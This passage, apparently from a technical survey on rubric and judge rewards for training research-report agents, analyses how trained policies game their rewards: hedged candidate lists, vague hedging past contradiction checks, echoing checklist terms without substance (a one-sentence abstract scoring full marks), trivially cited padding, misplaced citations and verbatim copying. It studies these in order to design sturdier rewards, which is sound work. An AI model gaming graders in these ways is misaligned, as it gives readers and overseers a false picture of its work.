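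Rewarding only the exact answer removes the incentive to list candidates, but it favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. A policy that says it can't determine the year gets 0, while one that guesses 2014 gets 0.5 on average. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards of this kind teach models to guess an answer and then check it, since guessing always beats giving up and the reward can't distinguish a derived answer from a lucky one. Testing this conjecture would require a training experiment. In a report, a model trained this way would probably state a single year with more confidence than the evidence supports.

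The stricter rules also penalize honest reports. If a report gives a calibrated probability for each of three years and a judge extracts all three, F1 and exact credit score it the same as a list without probabilities. One fix is to grade only the answer that the report presents as most likely. A report that gives 2014 a probability of 50% would then score 0.5 on average, the same as one that names only 2014, and a list that presents no answer as most likely would score zero.

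That rule still gives a report no more reward for saying 50% than for saying 99%. The Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts, is better. It adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for the right year and 0 for the others), and lower scores are better. Stating 50%, 30% and 20% gives an expected score of 0.62, stating a third for each year gives 0.67, and putting everything on 2014 gives 1.00. But the Brier score works only when the report gives numbers and the question has a known answer, which many research questions lack.

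### Training on a lenient reward

*A²Search* (2025) has direct evidence that a lenient reward teaches a model to enumerate. It trained a model on short questions, some of which were ambiguous and had several acceptable answers. For an answer with at least one match, the reward was roughly

reward = (1 − α) + α × F1

When α is 0.2, any list containing a match earns at least 0.8, however many wrong answers it contains. At this setting, the model quickly learned to give many answers, and the number kept rising. When α was 0.4, the number settled at a moderate level.

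In the example of the three years, if a list with no match earns nothing, then at an α of 0.2 listing all three years earns a reward of 0.90 and listing one earns 0.50. Raising α to 0.4 still favors the full list, which earns 0.80. If instead 2014 has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other years 0.05, an α of 0.4 favors committing to 2014, which earns 0.90, over listing all three, which earns 0.80. At 0.2 both options earn 0.90, so the reward doesn't favor committing even when the policy is nearly certain. The right value of α therefore depends on how often the policy is uncertain, which changes during training.

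The experiment used short answers, so it doesn't show how often this happens in reports. Listing several candidates is probably easier in a report, because a policy can spread them over several paragraphs, and a judge looking for one item isn't told to count the others.

Rewards for research agents are often also lenient in giving partial credit. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents to research questions involving images, and its judge compares the final answer with a reference and gives a mark between 0 and 1, because many of the answers are lists or descriptions that a model may get partly right. This could reward listing extra candidates, depending on how much the judge deducts for wrong ones. *Long-MDR* also doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation when computing advantages, so that small fluctuations in the judge's marks don't produce large advantages. This would also limit the advantage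 an agent gets when adding one more candidate raises its mark slightly.

### DeepSearchQA

In January 2026, researchers from Google and Kaggle published *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how often search agents list too many answers. It has 900 prompts in 17 fields, each with a reference set of correct answers. Some prompts have a single answer. Others ask for every item that meets some conditions, or combine several questions. One asks for all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023. Most prompts name a date or a fixed source so that the answers won't change. Three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the reference answers, and the team resolved disagreements or dropped the prompt.

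The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the response contains each reference answer and then lists any answers that aren't in the reference. The response falls into one of four categories:

- Fully correct: it has every reference answer and nothing else.
- Correct with extraneous answers: it has every reference answer and at least one wrong one.
- Partially correct: it has some of the reference answers, with or without wrong ones.
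- Fully incorrect: it has none of them.

Gupta and colleagues call the second category hedging. Their examples include answering "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup, and "Canberra or Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The benchmark gives hedged answers to single-answer prompts like these no credit, even though the standard F1 formula would give them 0.67. It uses standard F1 when the correct answer is a set.

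Kaggle ran the evaluation on ten systems. The table's fourth column, calculated from the two before it, shows how many of the responses that found every correct answer also added a wrong one.

| System | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Extras among complete responses | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 65.2% | 8.1% | 11% | 79.0 |
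| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.4% | 6.6% | 10% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 15% | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 21% | 66.5 |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 40.4% | 7.8% | 16% | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 5.9% | 19% | 43.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0% | 4.2% | 15% | 40.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 2.9% | 15% | 27.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 1.9% | 13% | 22.2 |

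The raw rates of extras run from 1.9% to 11.7% and are lowest for the weakest systems, because a response is counted only if it also found every correct answer, which those systems seldom did. Among responses that found every correct answer, the rate is between 10% and 21% for every system, with no clear relation to overall skill. Some of these rates are based on few responses (about 17 for Claude 4.5 Haiku), so small differences between them mean little.

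The raw rate also doesn't count wrong extras in partially correct responses, which made up between 13% and 28% of the total, depending on the system. In that respect, it understates how often systems include too much.

It also overstates hedging because a wrong extra item may be an ordinary mistake. For example, a model may list Pluto as a planet with full confidence. Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but failed to remove those who didn't meet the question's condition. The reader gets a wrong name either way, but the judge sees only the response, which may not show whether the name was a mistake or an attempt to cover several possibilities.

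F1 only lightly penalizes one extra item in a long list. A response that names the eight planets and Pluto scores 0.94. If the other eight items are certain, a policy trained on F1 maximizes its expected score by adding a ninth whenever that item is more likely than not to be on the reference list. That is a reasonable standard for a list, and exact credit implies the same one in this case. F1 becomes permissive when the other items are uncertain.

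DeepSearchQA tests the answer lists of finished systems, not their reports. Its results show that research agents often include wrong answers alongside correct ones, but they can't show that checklist training caused this, because nobody compared the same model before and after such training.

Newer results use different rules and tools. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, runs the same questions and counts a response only if it has every answer and no extras. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* page lists 77.0% as the best result in August 2026, for Claude Opus 5 on 745 questions. The models could read only excerpts from search results, not whole pages. With one search provider, raising the limit from one search turn to 25 increased GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 42.7% to 73.6%. The score doesn't separate failures caused by missing items from those caused by extras.

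In one of OpenRouter's sample runs, the model had to name the universities that appeared in three rankings. The correct answer had five. The model named two of them as its full answer, based on the ranking lists it could verify, and gave its confidence as 55%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it scored 0, the same as if it had invented five names. The answer's F1 score would have been 0.57.

In its July 2026 tests for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used mean F1 and gave its models full web pages, code tools and a budget of about a million tokens. LLM Stats' *DeepSearchQA* leaderboard lists a developer-reported score of 0.931 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. That is far above the 0.819 of the best system in the original table, though different tools and budgets may explain part of the gap. If the figure is right, the model gave few wrong extra answers on this benchmark. However, the questions are public,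 and OpenRouter warns that models may memorize the answers.

### How a contradiction check works

A research report rarely has a reference set of answers, so a developer usually can't compute F1. Many training rewards check claims against their sources, but this doesn't catch a hedged list of candidate claims. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026), for example, checks whether factual claims agree with their citations, and gives a score of 0 if a citation is made up. In the approval example, each of the three years comes from a real page, so a report that cites all three pages would pass.

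A contradiction check compares the report's claims with one another. It has four steps.

1. Extract the claims. A language model splits the report into short statements that make sense on their own. *Thomson* (2026), which trains a research agent on questions and checklists written by subject experts, does this one paragraph at a time instead of one sentence at a time. A paragraph is more likely to contain the date or definition that a claim depends on.
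2. Pair the claims that concern the same matter. A report with 60 claims has 1,770 possible pairs. If the software first sorts the claims into 12 topics of five claims each, only 120 pairs remain, but it will miss any contradiction between claims that it put under different topics.
3. Test whether both claims can hold. A judge sees "The pill received its first approval in 2014" and "The pill received its first approval in 2015" and should answer that they can't.
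4. Deduct points for each contradiction, or withhold credit for the criterion that the contradictory claims would have met.

*TVIR* (2026), which deals with reports that combine text and images, covers most of this in one request to a judge. The judge counts the distinct contradictions in a report. It must ignore differences in terminology unless they lead to a direct contradiction about the same thing. It must also ignore whether claims are true in the outside world, so a report that repeats the same wrong year throughout passes.

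Whether a contradiction check discourages listing several years depends on the size of the deduction. Suppose the presence criterion for the approval year is worth 1 point and the check deducts d points for each contradictory pair. Naming two years creates one pair and naming all three creates three, so the expected scores are 0.5 for one year, 0.8 − d for two and 1 − 3d for three. Naming all three has the highest expected score when d is below 0.1, naming two when d is between 0.1 and 0.3, and naming one only when d is above 0.3.

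A judge might reasonably count three conflicting years as one contradiction instead of three. Naming all three would then earn 1 − d, so d would have to exceed 0.5 to deter this. If the judge also missed 40% of contradictions, d would have to exceed 0.83, nearly the full value of the criterion. Withholding all credit for the criterion when the judge notices a conflict avoids the need to tune d, but the software has to match the contradiction to the right criterion.

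### False alarms

When the deduction for a contradiction is large, each false alarm lowers the score a lot. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs, a contradiction-free report with 60 claims gets about 18 false contradictions when the software compares every pair, and about one when it compares only pairs on the same topic. A more detailed report has more pairs and so more false alarms, which gives the policy an incentive to leave out detail.

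The false alarms will tend to involve claims that differ for a good reason, and three kinds of such claims are easy to foresee.

A report may say that a clinic treated 400 patients for insomnia in 2022 and 650 in 2025. If the extraction step drops the years, the two claims look incompatible.

Sources may also define the same term differently. One that counts anyone who sleeps badly may report that a third of adults have insomnia, while another that counts only people who meet the criteria for a disorder may report one in ten. Both figures can be right. A good report explains the difference, but the explanation may end up in a different claim from the figures.

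The most harmful false alarm occurs when a report describes a disagreement between its sources. "One trial found that the pill still worked after a year, and another found no effect after three months" is a consistent statement about two trials. If the extraction step shortens it to "the pill works after a year" and "the pill has no effect after three months", the judge flags a contradiction. A policy that loses points for this would learn to report only one of the trials, although an honest report should include both.

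*TVIR*'s prompt limits the judge to contradictions that would remain if all the citation markers and the reference list were deleted. If a report says in words that its sources disagree, that explanation survives the deletion, so the judge shouldn't count a contradiction. But if the report dates an approval to 2014 in one place and 2015 in another, and only the citation markers connect the dates to different sources, the judge should count one. That seems right, because a reader shouldn't have to look up the references to learn that the sources disagree.

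The obvious precaution is to record a date, a definition and a source with every claim, and to compare two claims only when these match. This rule is hard to apply when one of them is missing. If the judge treats two undated figures as contradictory, it will produce many false alarms. If it doesn't, the policy can avoid deductions by leaving out dates, which makes its reports less useful.

### Hedging more vaguely

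A policy can also keep its list and avoid contradictions by hedging each claim. "The pill received its first approval in 2014" contradicts "The pill received its first approval in 2015", but "Approval may have come in 2014" is compatible with "Some accounts suggest 2015". A contradiction check would correctly pass the hedged pair, and a lenient judge would still credit the report with giving the year. Because the check catches careless lists more easily than carefully hedged ones, training against it could teach the policy to hedge its lists.

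The policy could go further and write that approval came "in the mid-2010s", which a judge may accept even though it names no year. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge wrongly credited a criterion. In 21% of them, the judge had accepted a passage on the right topic without checking for the precise claim, and in another 18% it had inferred a claim that the answer never stated. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix was almost the same.

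A search agent can also pass a contradiction check by attributing each candidate claim to a source. The web is large enough that the agent can often find a page for each year, so it can truthfully write "one source gives 2014, another 2015 and a third 2016." To penalize this without penalizing real disputes, the judge would have to assess whether the sources deserve equal weight, which is much harder than checking whether two sentences conflict.

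So a contradiction check probably works better alongside a criterion that requires the report to commit to an answer, such as "States 2014 as the most likely year of first approval, and attributes any other year it mentions to a source." The report on the register and the manufacturer's history could meet this criterion if it said which of the two is more reliable, but a list of possible years could not. Where experts are divided, the criterion would have to require an account of the dispute instead, so whoever writes it has to know whether experts disagree.

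### An untested remedy for reports

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) lists handling contradictions and calibrating uncertainty among the qualities of a good report. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) observed that few methods could model consistency across several documents, an ability it considered critical when sources conflict.

*Thomson*'s training reward compares a report's claims with one another, as a contradiction check would, but it does so to find support. When a claim has no citation of its own, or the evidence doesn't bear on it, the software looks for other claims in the report that support it. A sound conclusion that the policy drew from cited facts can then still count as supported. The reward isn't designed to penalize two well-sourced claims that conflict, and *Thomson* doesn't measure the effect of such a penalty. *TVIR* counts contradictions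 in evaluation, not as a reward.

Nobody seems to have tested the proposed contradiction check in training report-writing agents. A useful test would be to train two policies on the same checklists, one with the check and one without, and count both contradictions and unranked lists of candidate claims. If the check reduced contradictions but made the lists more common, the policy would only have learned to hedge more vaguely.

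## Echoing a criterion's words without the substance

A report echoes a criterion when it uses the criterion's terms without making the required claim, supporting it or using it. A mild case is dating an approval to "the mid-2010s" when the criterion requires the year. One criterion on the insomnia checklist requires the size of the effect found in trials, and a plainer case of echoing it would be "Clinical trials have measured the effect size of cognitive behavioural therapy." That sentence has the right words, but the reader still doesn't know how well the therapy works.

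Unlike padding, which adds unnecessary information, an echo leaves out information the reader needs. It takes only a sentence, so length penalties barely affect it. An echo earns credit when the criterion requires only a mention of the topic, or when the judge accepts a mention of the topic in place of the required claim. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges commonly make this second error.

### One criterion in three wordings

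How empty a sentence can be and still pass depends on the wording of the criterion. Here is one point about insomnia, worded in three ways:

| The criterion | A sentence that can pass |
| --- | --- |
| Discusses how long the benefits of therapy last compared with those of sleeping pills | "How long the benefits last is an important difference between therapy and sleeping pills." |
| States that the benefits of therapy outlast those of sleeping pills | "The benefits of therapy outlast those of sleeping pills." |
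| States that the benefits of therapy outlast those of sleeping pills, and cites a study showing this | The same sentence, with a link to a study that never looked at sleeping pills |

A strict judge might fail the sentence in the top row, because mentioning a difference is not discussing it. But "discusses" sets no clear standard, so a lenient judge could defend passing it.

The sentence in the middle row makes a claim that some readers could use, but it becomes an echo when nothing else in the report depends on it. The same report could recommend sleeping pills for long-term use two paragraphs later and still meet the criterion.

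The wording in the bottom row helps only if the judge reads the study, because a judge that just checks for a link will accept a link to any study.

The policy never sees the checklist, so it also has to guess what to echo. If a criterion names only a topic, guessing the topic is enough. If it includes a finding, such as which of two treatments lasts longer, the policy must also guess the finding, and a blind guess is right half the time. If it includes a figure, a blind guess is almost never right. Echoing therefore earns less reward when criteria are more specific, even with the same judge.

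Even a specific criterion can be met without substance if it only requires a mention. Shao and colleagues' example of a specific criterion was "should mention benchmarks A and B". A policy has to know the field to name those benchmarks, but a sentence that only lists them would pass.

### A perfect score from one sentence

Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *ACTG-ARL*, encountered an extreme case while trying to generate synthetic scientific abstracts that resemble a private collection without revealing what any document in it says. They gave a one-billion-parameter model a description with eight fields, including the research area, the organism and the type of experiment, and the model had to write an abstract to fit. Another language model read the abstract and filled in the same eight fields. The reward was the share of fields that matched the original description.

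The real abstracts averaged about 300 tokens, but during reinforcement learning the model began to write very short summaries. One was a 16-word sentence that said only that researchers had tested whether modulating spatial memory formation preserves synaptic plasticity in fruit fly larvae. It scored 8 out of 8, although it didn't report what the researchers found.

A word or two was probably enough to fill most of the fields. "Drosophila" gives the organism, and "synaptic" suggests both neuroscience and work on cells. The disease field recorded that no specific disease was mentioned, which is true of any text that leaves diseases out. Another field listed the sample as cell or animal replicates. The sentence doesn't mention samples, so the model filling in the fields must have inferred this, perhaps because it had to pick from a fixed list of options.

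A high coverage score doesn't require length, and controls on length could make this kind of hacking worse. The brevity bonus in *Baichuan-M2* would add 0.80 to a sentence of 25 tokens and 0.23 to an abstract of 300 tokens, if both were good enough to qualify.

The example is weaker evidence of how often research agents echo a criterion's words, because Hu and colleagues' model had all eight fields in its prompt. That made them much easier to match than a hidden checklist.

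Hu and colleagues fixed the problem by training the model to imitate full abstracts at the same time:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + γ × imitation loss

They got the abstracts by having the model write several candidates for each description before reinforcement learning began, and keeping the one that matched the most fields. The weight γ started high and fell steadily during training. The resulting model matched about as many fields as the one trained by reinforcement learning alone, and its abstracts stayed close to the real ones in a statistical comparison.

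A developer of research agents could do the same with reports. The imitation examples would keep the form of a full report, but a judge that rewards echoes would tend to select examples that contain them.

### What a judge can tell from the text alone

A judge that sees only a report and a criterion can check whether the report matches the criterion, but not whether its claims are true or come from the cited sources, except where the judge happens to have background knowledge of the subject.

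The judge in the ProRubric study resisted echoes that named only a general topic but rewarded those that named a specific checklist item. The researchers had the checklist when they wrote these echoes, but a policy would have to guess the item.

Judges also seem to have particular trouble with sources in scientific reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) sorted judges' errors on two sets of research reports, one covering scientific research in English and the other covering deep-research tasks in Chinese. Gaps in the judge's knowledge and failures to assess sourcing made up over 30% of the errors on the English set, but under 10% on the Chinese set. Errors about structure or the trade-off between breadth and coverage made up under 2% on the English set and about 19% on the Chinese set. The sets differ in both language and type of task, so the cause of these differences isn't clear.

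Replacing the judge with an expert may not help much. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had specialists with PhD-level knowledge check claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Unassisted, the specialists were right 60.8% of the time. If half the claims were true, guessing would have scored 50%.

### Tying credit to evidence

One remedy is to give credit only when the judge can find support for a claim in the pages the report cites. Zhang, Lv and colleagues built a reward of this kind, which they call citation-aware rubric rewards, in *Chaining the Evidence* (ACL 2026).

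They trained search agents on 2,234 questions from DeepDive, a public dataset. The questions have short answers but take several steps to solve, because they describe people, places and things without naming them. An invented example is "What is the home town of the chemist who first made the active ingredient of a sleeping pill sold by a company with headquarters in a former Olympic host city?"

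Echoing would be especially easy here because the criteria come directly from the question, which the agent can read. Before training, a language model splits each question into simple statements with blanks for the unnamed items. In the example, the question is split into five statements, including "[company] sells [pill]" and "[city] has hosted the Olympics".

The judge then works through three steps:

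1. It checks which of the blanks the final response fills with a name. "The company has its headquarters in an Olympic city" repeats the question but names neither the company nor the city, so it gets no credit.
2. It puts the names into the statements and checks whether the cited pages fully support each one. The software gives it the parts of those pages that the agent saw during its search.
3. The software starts from the final answer and follows the supported statements from one name to the next. Only the statements that it can reach in this way count.

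The reward is the number of reachable statements divided by the number of all statements. Suppose the agent names everything in the example, but none of its cited pages show that the company sells the pill:

| Statement | Supported by a cited page | Reachable from the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chemist comes from the town | yes | yes |
| The chemist first made the pill's active ingredient | yes | yes |
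| The company sells the pill | no | no |
| The company has its headquarters in the city | yes | no |
| The city has hosted the Olympics | yes | no |

Counting supported statements would give 4/5, but the reward is 2/5. The lower reward is right because an agent could pick any company in any Olympic city and find pages to support the last two statements. The chain check requires the agent to use its evidence, so it catches echoing that a check for support alone would miss.

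The evidence score only adds to the reward when the final answer is right:

reward = 0.7 × answer + 0.3 × answer × (evidence score / best evidence score in the group)

Here "answer" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two correct responses with evidence scores of 0.4 and 0.8 would receive 0.85 and 1 if 0.8 was the best score in the group. A wrong answer receives 0, however well the agent documents it.

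### Whether the evidence check helped

Zhang and colleagues tested agents with 4 and 30 billion parameters on four sets of hard search questions. They also removed parts of the method from the smaller agent to see which mattered. The table averages its accuracy over the four sets, with a context limit of 128,000 tokens:

| Training of the 4B agent | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
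| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Full method | 36.6% |
| Full method without the naming step | 34.3% |
| Full method without the chain check | 31.9% |
| Full method, with evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Removing the chain check lowered the score by 4.7 points, twice as much as removing the naming step. Zhang and colleagues report that without the chain check, agents learned to find names that fitted single statements but were unrelated to the answer.

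The bottom row shows that giving evidence credit to wrong answers left the agent less accurate than it was before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a group contains few correct answers, some wrong ones receive a positive advantage. This is a reason for caution about using the reward on reports, because a report on insomnia treatments, for example, has no reference answer that could decide whether its evidence should count.

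They also examined how well the 30B agents documented their answers. For this they took questions that every agent had solved, with an average of 10.1 statements per question:

| Training of the 30B agent | Pages cited | Statements with all names given | Supported | Reachable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
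| Full method | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the documentation worse, while the full method improved it. The improvement is modest, given that these columns measure almost exactly what the full method rewards. Even the best agent supported only about half of the chain on questions it answered correctly.

The judge appears fairly reliable on attempts the agent made before reinforcement learning. Humans who reviewed ten of these attempts disagreed with 2.3% of the judge's decisions about names and 4.9% of its decisions about support. Checking later attempts would be more informative, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge made more mistakes in the policy's favour as training went on.

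For open-ended reports, Zhang and colleagues used DeepResearch Bench, whose 100 tasks call for PhD-level research. A judge scores each report on four qualities:

| Training of the 30B agent | Overall | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Following instructions | Readability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 37.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 | 46.8 | 43.2 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 39.3 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 47.7 | 44.9 |
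| Full method | 42.0 | 39.8 | 35.9 | 48.5 | 46.6 |

The 4B agent also scored 2.7 points higher with the full method than with a reward for correct answers only. This is impressive because the agents' reinforcement learning involved no reports. Insight improved more than comprehensiveness, which would be unexpected if the agent had only learned to mention more. OpenAI's research agent still had the highest score, 46.5.

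None of the four qualities depends on whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. The benchmark tests this separately with FACT, which the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes as pairing each statement with its web address and checking the page. The quality scores therefore can't show whether the better reports contained fewer echoes or better support.

Applying the reward itself to reports would be harder. Zhang and colleagues concede that their criteria depend on how the questions are built, and that an open-ended question may not state everything a good answer needs. For example, someone asking about insomnia treatments doesn't supply statements with blanks to fill in.

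### Criteria from a tree of evidence

Zhu and colleagues have a way around this. They collect the evidence first, and then write the question and its checklist to fit it.

The process starts with a topic from Wikipedia or OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers. A language model turns the topic into a broad question, retrieves documents and proposes narrower questions, each of which must have its own documents. The software repeats this up to three levels down, with at most six branches at the top, four at the next level and three below that. The resulting trees average about 54 questions, 39 of which have no narrower questions below them.

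In another pass back up the tree, a language model picks about five of the narrowest questions, merges them into one research question, and writes about seven weighted criteria. Roughly 58% of the criteria are factual and come with supporting passages. The rest concern reasoning, such as a comparison or a conclusion, and have no passages. GPT-5.1 then checks each question with its criteria and revises nearly all of them.

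Parts of this design should discourage echoing. For a factual criterion, the judge receives the supporting passages, so it can check the report's claim against them instead of relying on its own knowledge. The prompt also instructs the judge not to reward a report for merely mentioning related topics. During training, the policy searches the same collections that the criteria came from, so it can look up the facts and has less incentive to bluff.

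The judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4, and the prompt describes a 1 as "mostly generic, weak, or poorly connected". A generic sentence can therefore earn a quarter of the credit for a criterion. With seven equally weighted criteria, that adds 0.036 to the checklist score and 0.018 to the total reward. This small gain still gives the report a large advantage when the other reports in its group are tied.

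The reasoning criteria are harder to judge. They are meant to identify reports that list facts without using them, but without passages, the judge has nothing to compare the report with. The sentence "Taken together, these treatments involve different trade-offs" sounds like a synthesis but could follow almost any list of treatments.

To test the criteria directly, Zhu and colleagues took reports on 750 questions and changed three to five facts in each, such as names, dates and negations. They then scored the original and altered versions with two sets of criteria. The original scored higher in 93.9% of pairs under the criteria from the tree, and in 86.8% under those written after an ordinary search.

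This is good evidence that the tree produces better factual criteria, though the comparison may favour the tree somewhat because the reports came from an agent trained on criteria of this kind. It is only indirect evidence about echoing. A criterion that catches a wrong date should also catch a missing one, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the criteria catch a finding that has been replaced with a sentence that only names its topic.

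In another experiment, they trained on the same questions with different criteria for 75 steps and averaged the scores on three research benchmarks:

| Source of the criteria | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence tree, with revision | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, without revision | 65.6 |
| Written from memory | 64.8 |
| Written after a search | 63.3 |

Without revision, the tree was only 0.8 points better than writing criteria from memory. Criteria written after a search came last, even though Shao and colleagues had found that searching first makes criteria more specific. Specific criteria may not help much if they cover the wrong parts of the question. In these experiments, the tree improved the criteria, but whether it also reduces echoing remains open.

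### Citations that add little

A policy can respond to an evidence requirement by adding citations to sentences that are easy to support. For example, it can write "Insomnia is a common sleep disorder" and link to a page containing the same statement. The sentence is then supported, but the reader still learns nothing from it.

The citation reward in Zhu and colleagues' training, which is separate from the checklist, shows how this could raise a report's reward. The software splits a report into claims, and a judge checks whether the cited passage supports each claim and is relevant to it. A claim gets full marks if it passes both checks, and the citation reward depends mostly on the average over all claims. Suppose a report has ten claims averaging 0.6. Adding ten obvious claims with perfect citations, which requires no research on the question, raises the average to 0.8 and the total reward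 by 0.024. That increase is about a third of the reward for meeting one criterion on a checklist of seven equally weighted criteria.

A sentence can also get full marks without a citation if the judge decides it doesn't need one, as with an introduction or a transition. The instructions for "fully supported" describe the claim and the passage as almost identical, which favours copying over explaining. Shao and colleagues saw verbatim copying in DR Tulu as well.

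A smaller part of the citation reward depends on how many sources a report cites and where the citations appear. The reward for number reaches its maximum at six distinct sources, and spreading the citations evenly through the report adds a little more. Neither makes the report better supported, but together they can change the total reward by at most about 0.02.

Reinforcement learning raised the precision of the agent's citations from 83.9 to 91.5 and their recall from 61.4 to 72.2 on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, so these incentives don't appear to have harmed its citations. However, these scores measure whether claims have relevant support, and an agent could also raise them by making obvious claims and citing them accurately.

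Zhang and colleagues' reward could be gamed in a different way, by attaching the wrong link to each claim. The software reads at most 20 pages, because an agent could otherwise cite a huge number in the hope that one of them supports each statement. But the judge checks every statement against all the cited pages together, so the response would lose nothing as long as the right pages appeared somewhere among its citations. A reader who followed a link to check a claim would find that the page doesn't support it.

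Misplaced citations are common in finished products. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of public search engines and research agents, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, depending on the system. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main work of using a research agent is now tracing which passage supports which sentence, rather than reading the report. They propose measuring how much effort this tracing takes, how many claims have a traceable source, and whether those sources support the claims.

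Matching a claim to its source is harder than finding the same words or figures in both. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a program that checks the numbers in papers written by AI agents against the agents' own result files. The number 0.1000 in one paper matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. The closest match was a configuration setting, and human annotators agreed that the number was not the result the sentence described. A policy could exploit a check for matching numbers just as it exploits a judge that matches words.

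Some evaluations of research reports check more than whether claims are supported. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) first checks whether a report states and supports a claim, and also rates claims for relevance, clarity and how well the report puts them in context. A fact about how common insomnia is should score low on relevance when the question is whether to take a pill. In *CompareDR* (2026), a judge reviews its earlier marks after a fact-check against original sources. It may change a mark only if it names the premise that the new evidence overturned and explains why this affects the score. Both methods are designed for evaluation, and using either in training would add computation to each step.

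Even a perfect check of this kind would miss some flaws. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* points out that a page can support a statement without being authoritative or true. A report can also leave out the evidence against its claims. Suppose one trial found that a sleeping pill still worked after a year and three others found that it didn't. A report that cites only the favourable trial makes a specific claim, links it to the right page and uses it in its recommendation. It would pass every check on what it says and could lose points only if a criterion covered the other three trials.

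## Changing the checklist during training and detecting hacking early

The remedies in the earlier sections change the wording of a checklist or the way software combines its marks. Each question still keeps the same checklist throughout training, so the policy has a fixed target. A developer can instead change the criteria as the policy changes, or detect when hacking begins and step in.

### Why a fixed checklist gets easier to exploit

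GRPO uses only the differences in score between reports on the same question, so a criterion that all eight reports meet has no effect on the update. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted criteria. Early in training, the reports differ on seven of them, mostly because some reports contain better information. Later, every report meets eight of the criteria, and none meets the ninth because it is too hard. The reports then differ only on the tenth, where the judge accepts a passing mention, so the whole advantage depends on whether a report includes that mention.

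Yang and colleagues trained models to roughly this stage. Between steps 400 and 600 of their medical run with an eight-billion-parameter (8B) model, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave answers 98% of the checklist weight. Every 20 steps, they also tested the model on a hard subset of HealthBench and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge can't explain why the scores diverged, because it would shift that judge's whole curve by the same amount.

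### How DR Tulu rewrites its criteria

In DR Tulu's training, each question has permanent criteria, which come from a search before training, and a changing set. Whenever a question comes up, the training goes through four steps:

1. The policy writes eight reports, each after its own searches.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the question, the reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or useful facts that the existing criteria miss, and negative ones describe faults.
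3. The judge marks every report on the permanent criteria, the ones kept from last time and the new ones. The scores then update the policy.
4. The software discards any changing criterion on which all eight reports got the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps at most five.

GPT-4.1 has an advantage over the policy here because it can compare eight reports and use the results of eight sets of searches. About 52% of the new criteria were specific, close to the 56% for the permanent ones, and a model with web search found no errors in the facts they stated.

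As an example of a hack that negative criteria can suppress, Shao and colleagues give copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. The citation reward explains why this pays. For each claim, a judge rates how fully the cited passage supports it and whether the passage is relevant, and the software combines the two ratings into an F1 score. Then

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a retrieved passage

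A report made of sentences copied from their own sources earns 1, because each sentence gets full marks. A report that combines findings in its own words earns only 0.8 if the judge considers each claim partly supported. A criterion against copying can offset that difference, but the paper doesn't report how often the policy copied or how much the negative criteria reduced copying.

It does track a different fault in a small experiment. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without search, on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. At first, the only criterion was that the response should mention the first paper on the technique. Some responses contained Python code, which few people would think to forbid in a checklist for a survey. When GPT-4.1 could add criteria during training, it penalized the irrelevant code,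 and fewer responses contained it. This is a favourable case, since code in a survey is much easier to notice than padding.

### Hacks that the new criteria can miss

The method works best on a hack that only some of the reports use. If one of eight reports has a fault, the marks for a criterion against it have a standard deviation of 0.33. If four have it, the standard deviation is 0.5. If all eight have it, the standard deviation is zero and the software discards the criterion. GPT-4.1 is also instructed to leave out anything that applies equally to all the reports. Keeping the criterion wouldn't help, because GRPO subtracts the mean, which cancels a penalty that all eight reports share. The method therefore has to penalize a hack before it spreads to every report.

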